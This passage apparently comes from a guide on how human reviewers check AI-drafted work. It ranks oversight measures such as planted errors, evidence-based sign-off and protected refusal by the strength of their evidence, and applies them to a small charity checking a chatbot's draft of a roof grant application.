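Chaturvedi and colleagues found that writers on AI accountability argue for most of their proposed mechanisms without measuring them. The ranking below, from stronger to weaker evidence, is therefore a judgement. None of the evidence comes from project reviews.

| Measure | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Long use in airports to measure detection; less certain as a way to improve it | High |
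| Practice without AI | Studies of airport screeners support regular training; evidence for rotation is weaker | Medium |
| Estimate first | Controlled experiments with mixed results | Medium to high |
| Evidence instead of a tick | Indirect support from studies of explanations and coding | Low |
| Time budget and volume cap | Indirect support from interviews and a timed experiment | Medium |
| Monitoring approval patterns | Mainly proposals; a random re-check makes the figures more useful | Low for the figures, medium for the re-check |
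| Protected refusal | Mainly argument | Low |

A small project should start with evidence-based sign-off and protected refusal, even though planted errors rank higher. Both take little effort, and they work together because a reviewer who can't find a source needs to be able to refuse to sign off. A team of three could hardly keep a planted error secret, and would learn little from the few it had time to plant.

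For the village hall's £90,000 roof application, the treasurer would note beside each figure in the chatbot's draft which quotation and page it came from. The chair would agree not to submit the application until every figure had a source. With another half hour, the treasurer could add up the roofers' quotations before opening the draft, then compare her total with the chatbot's.
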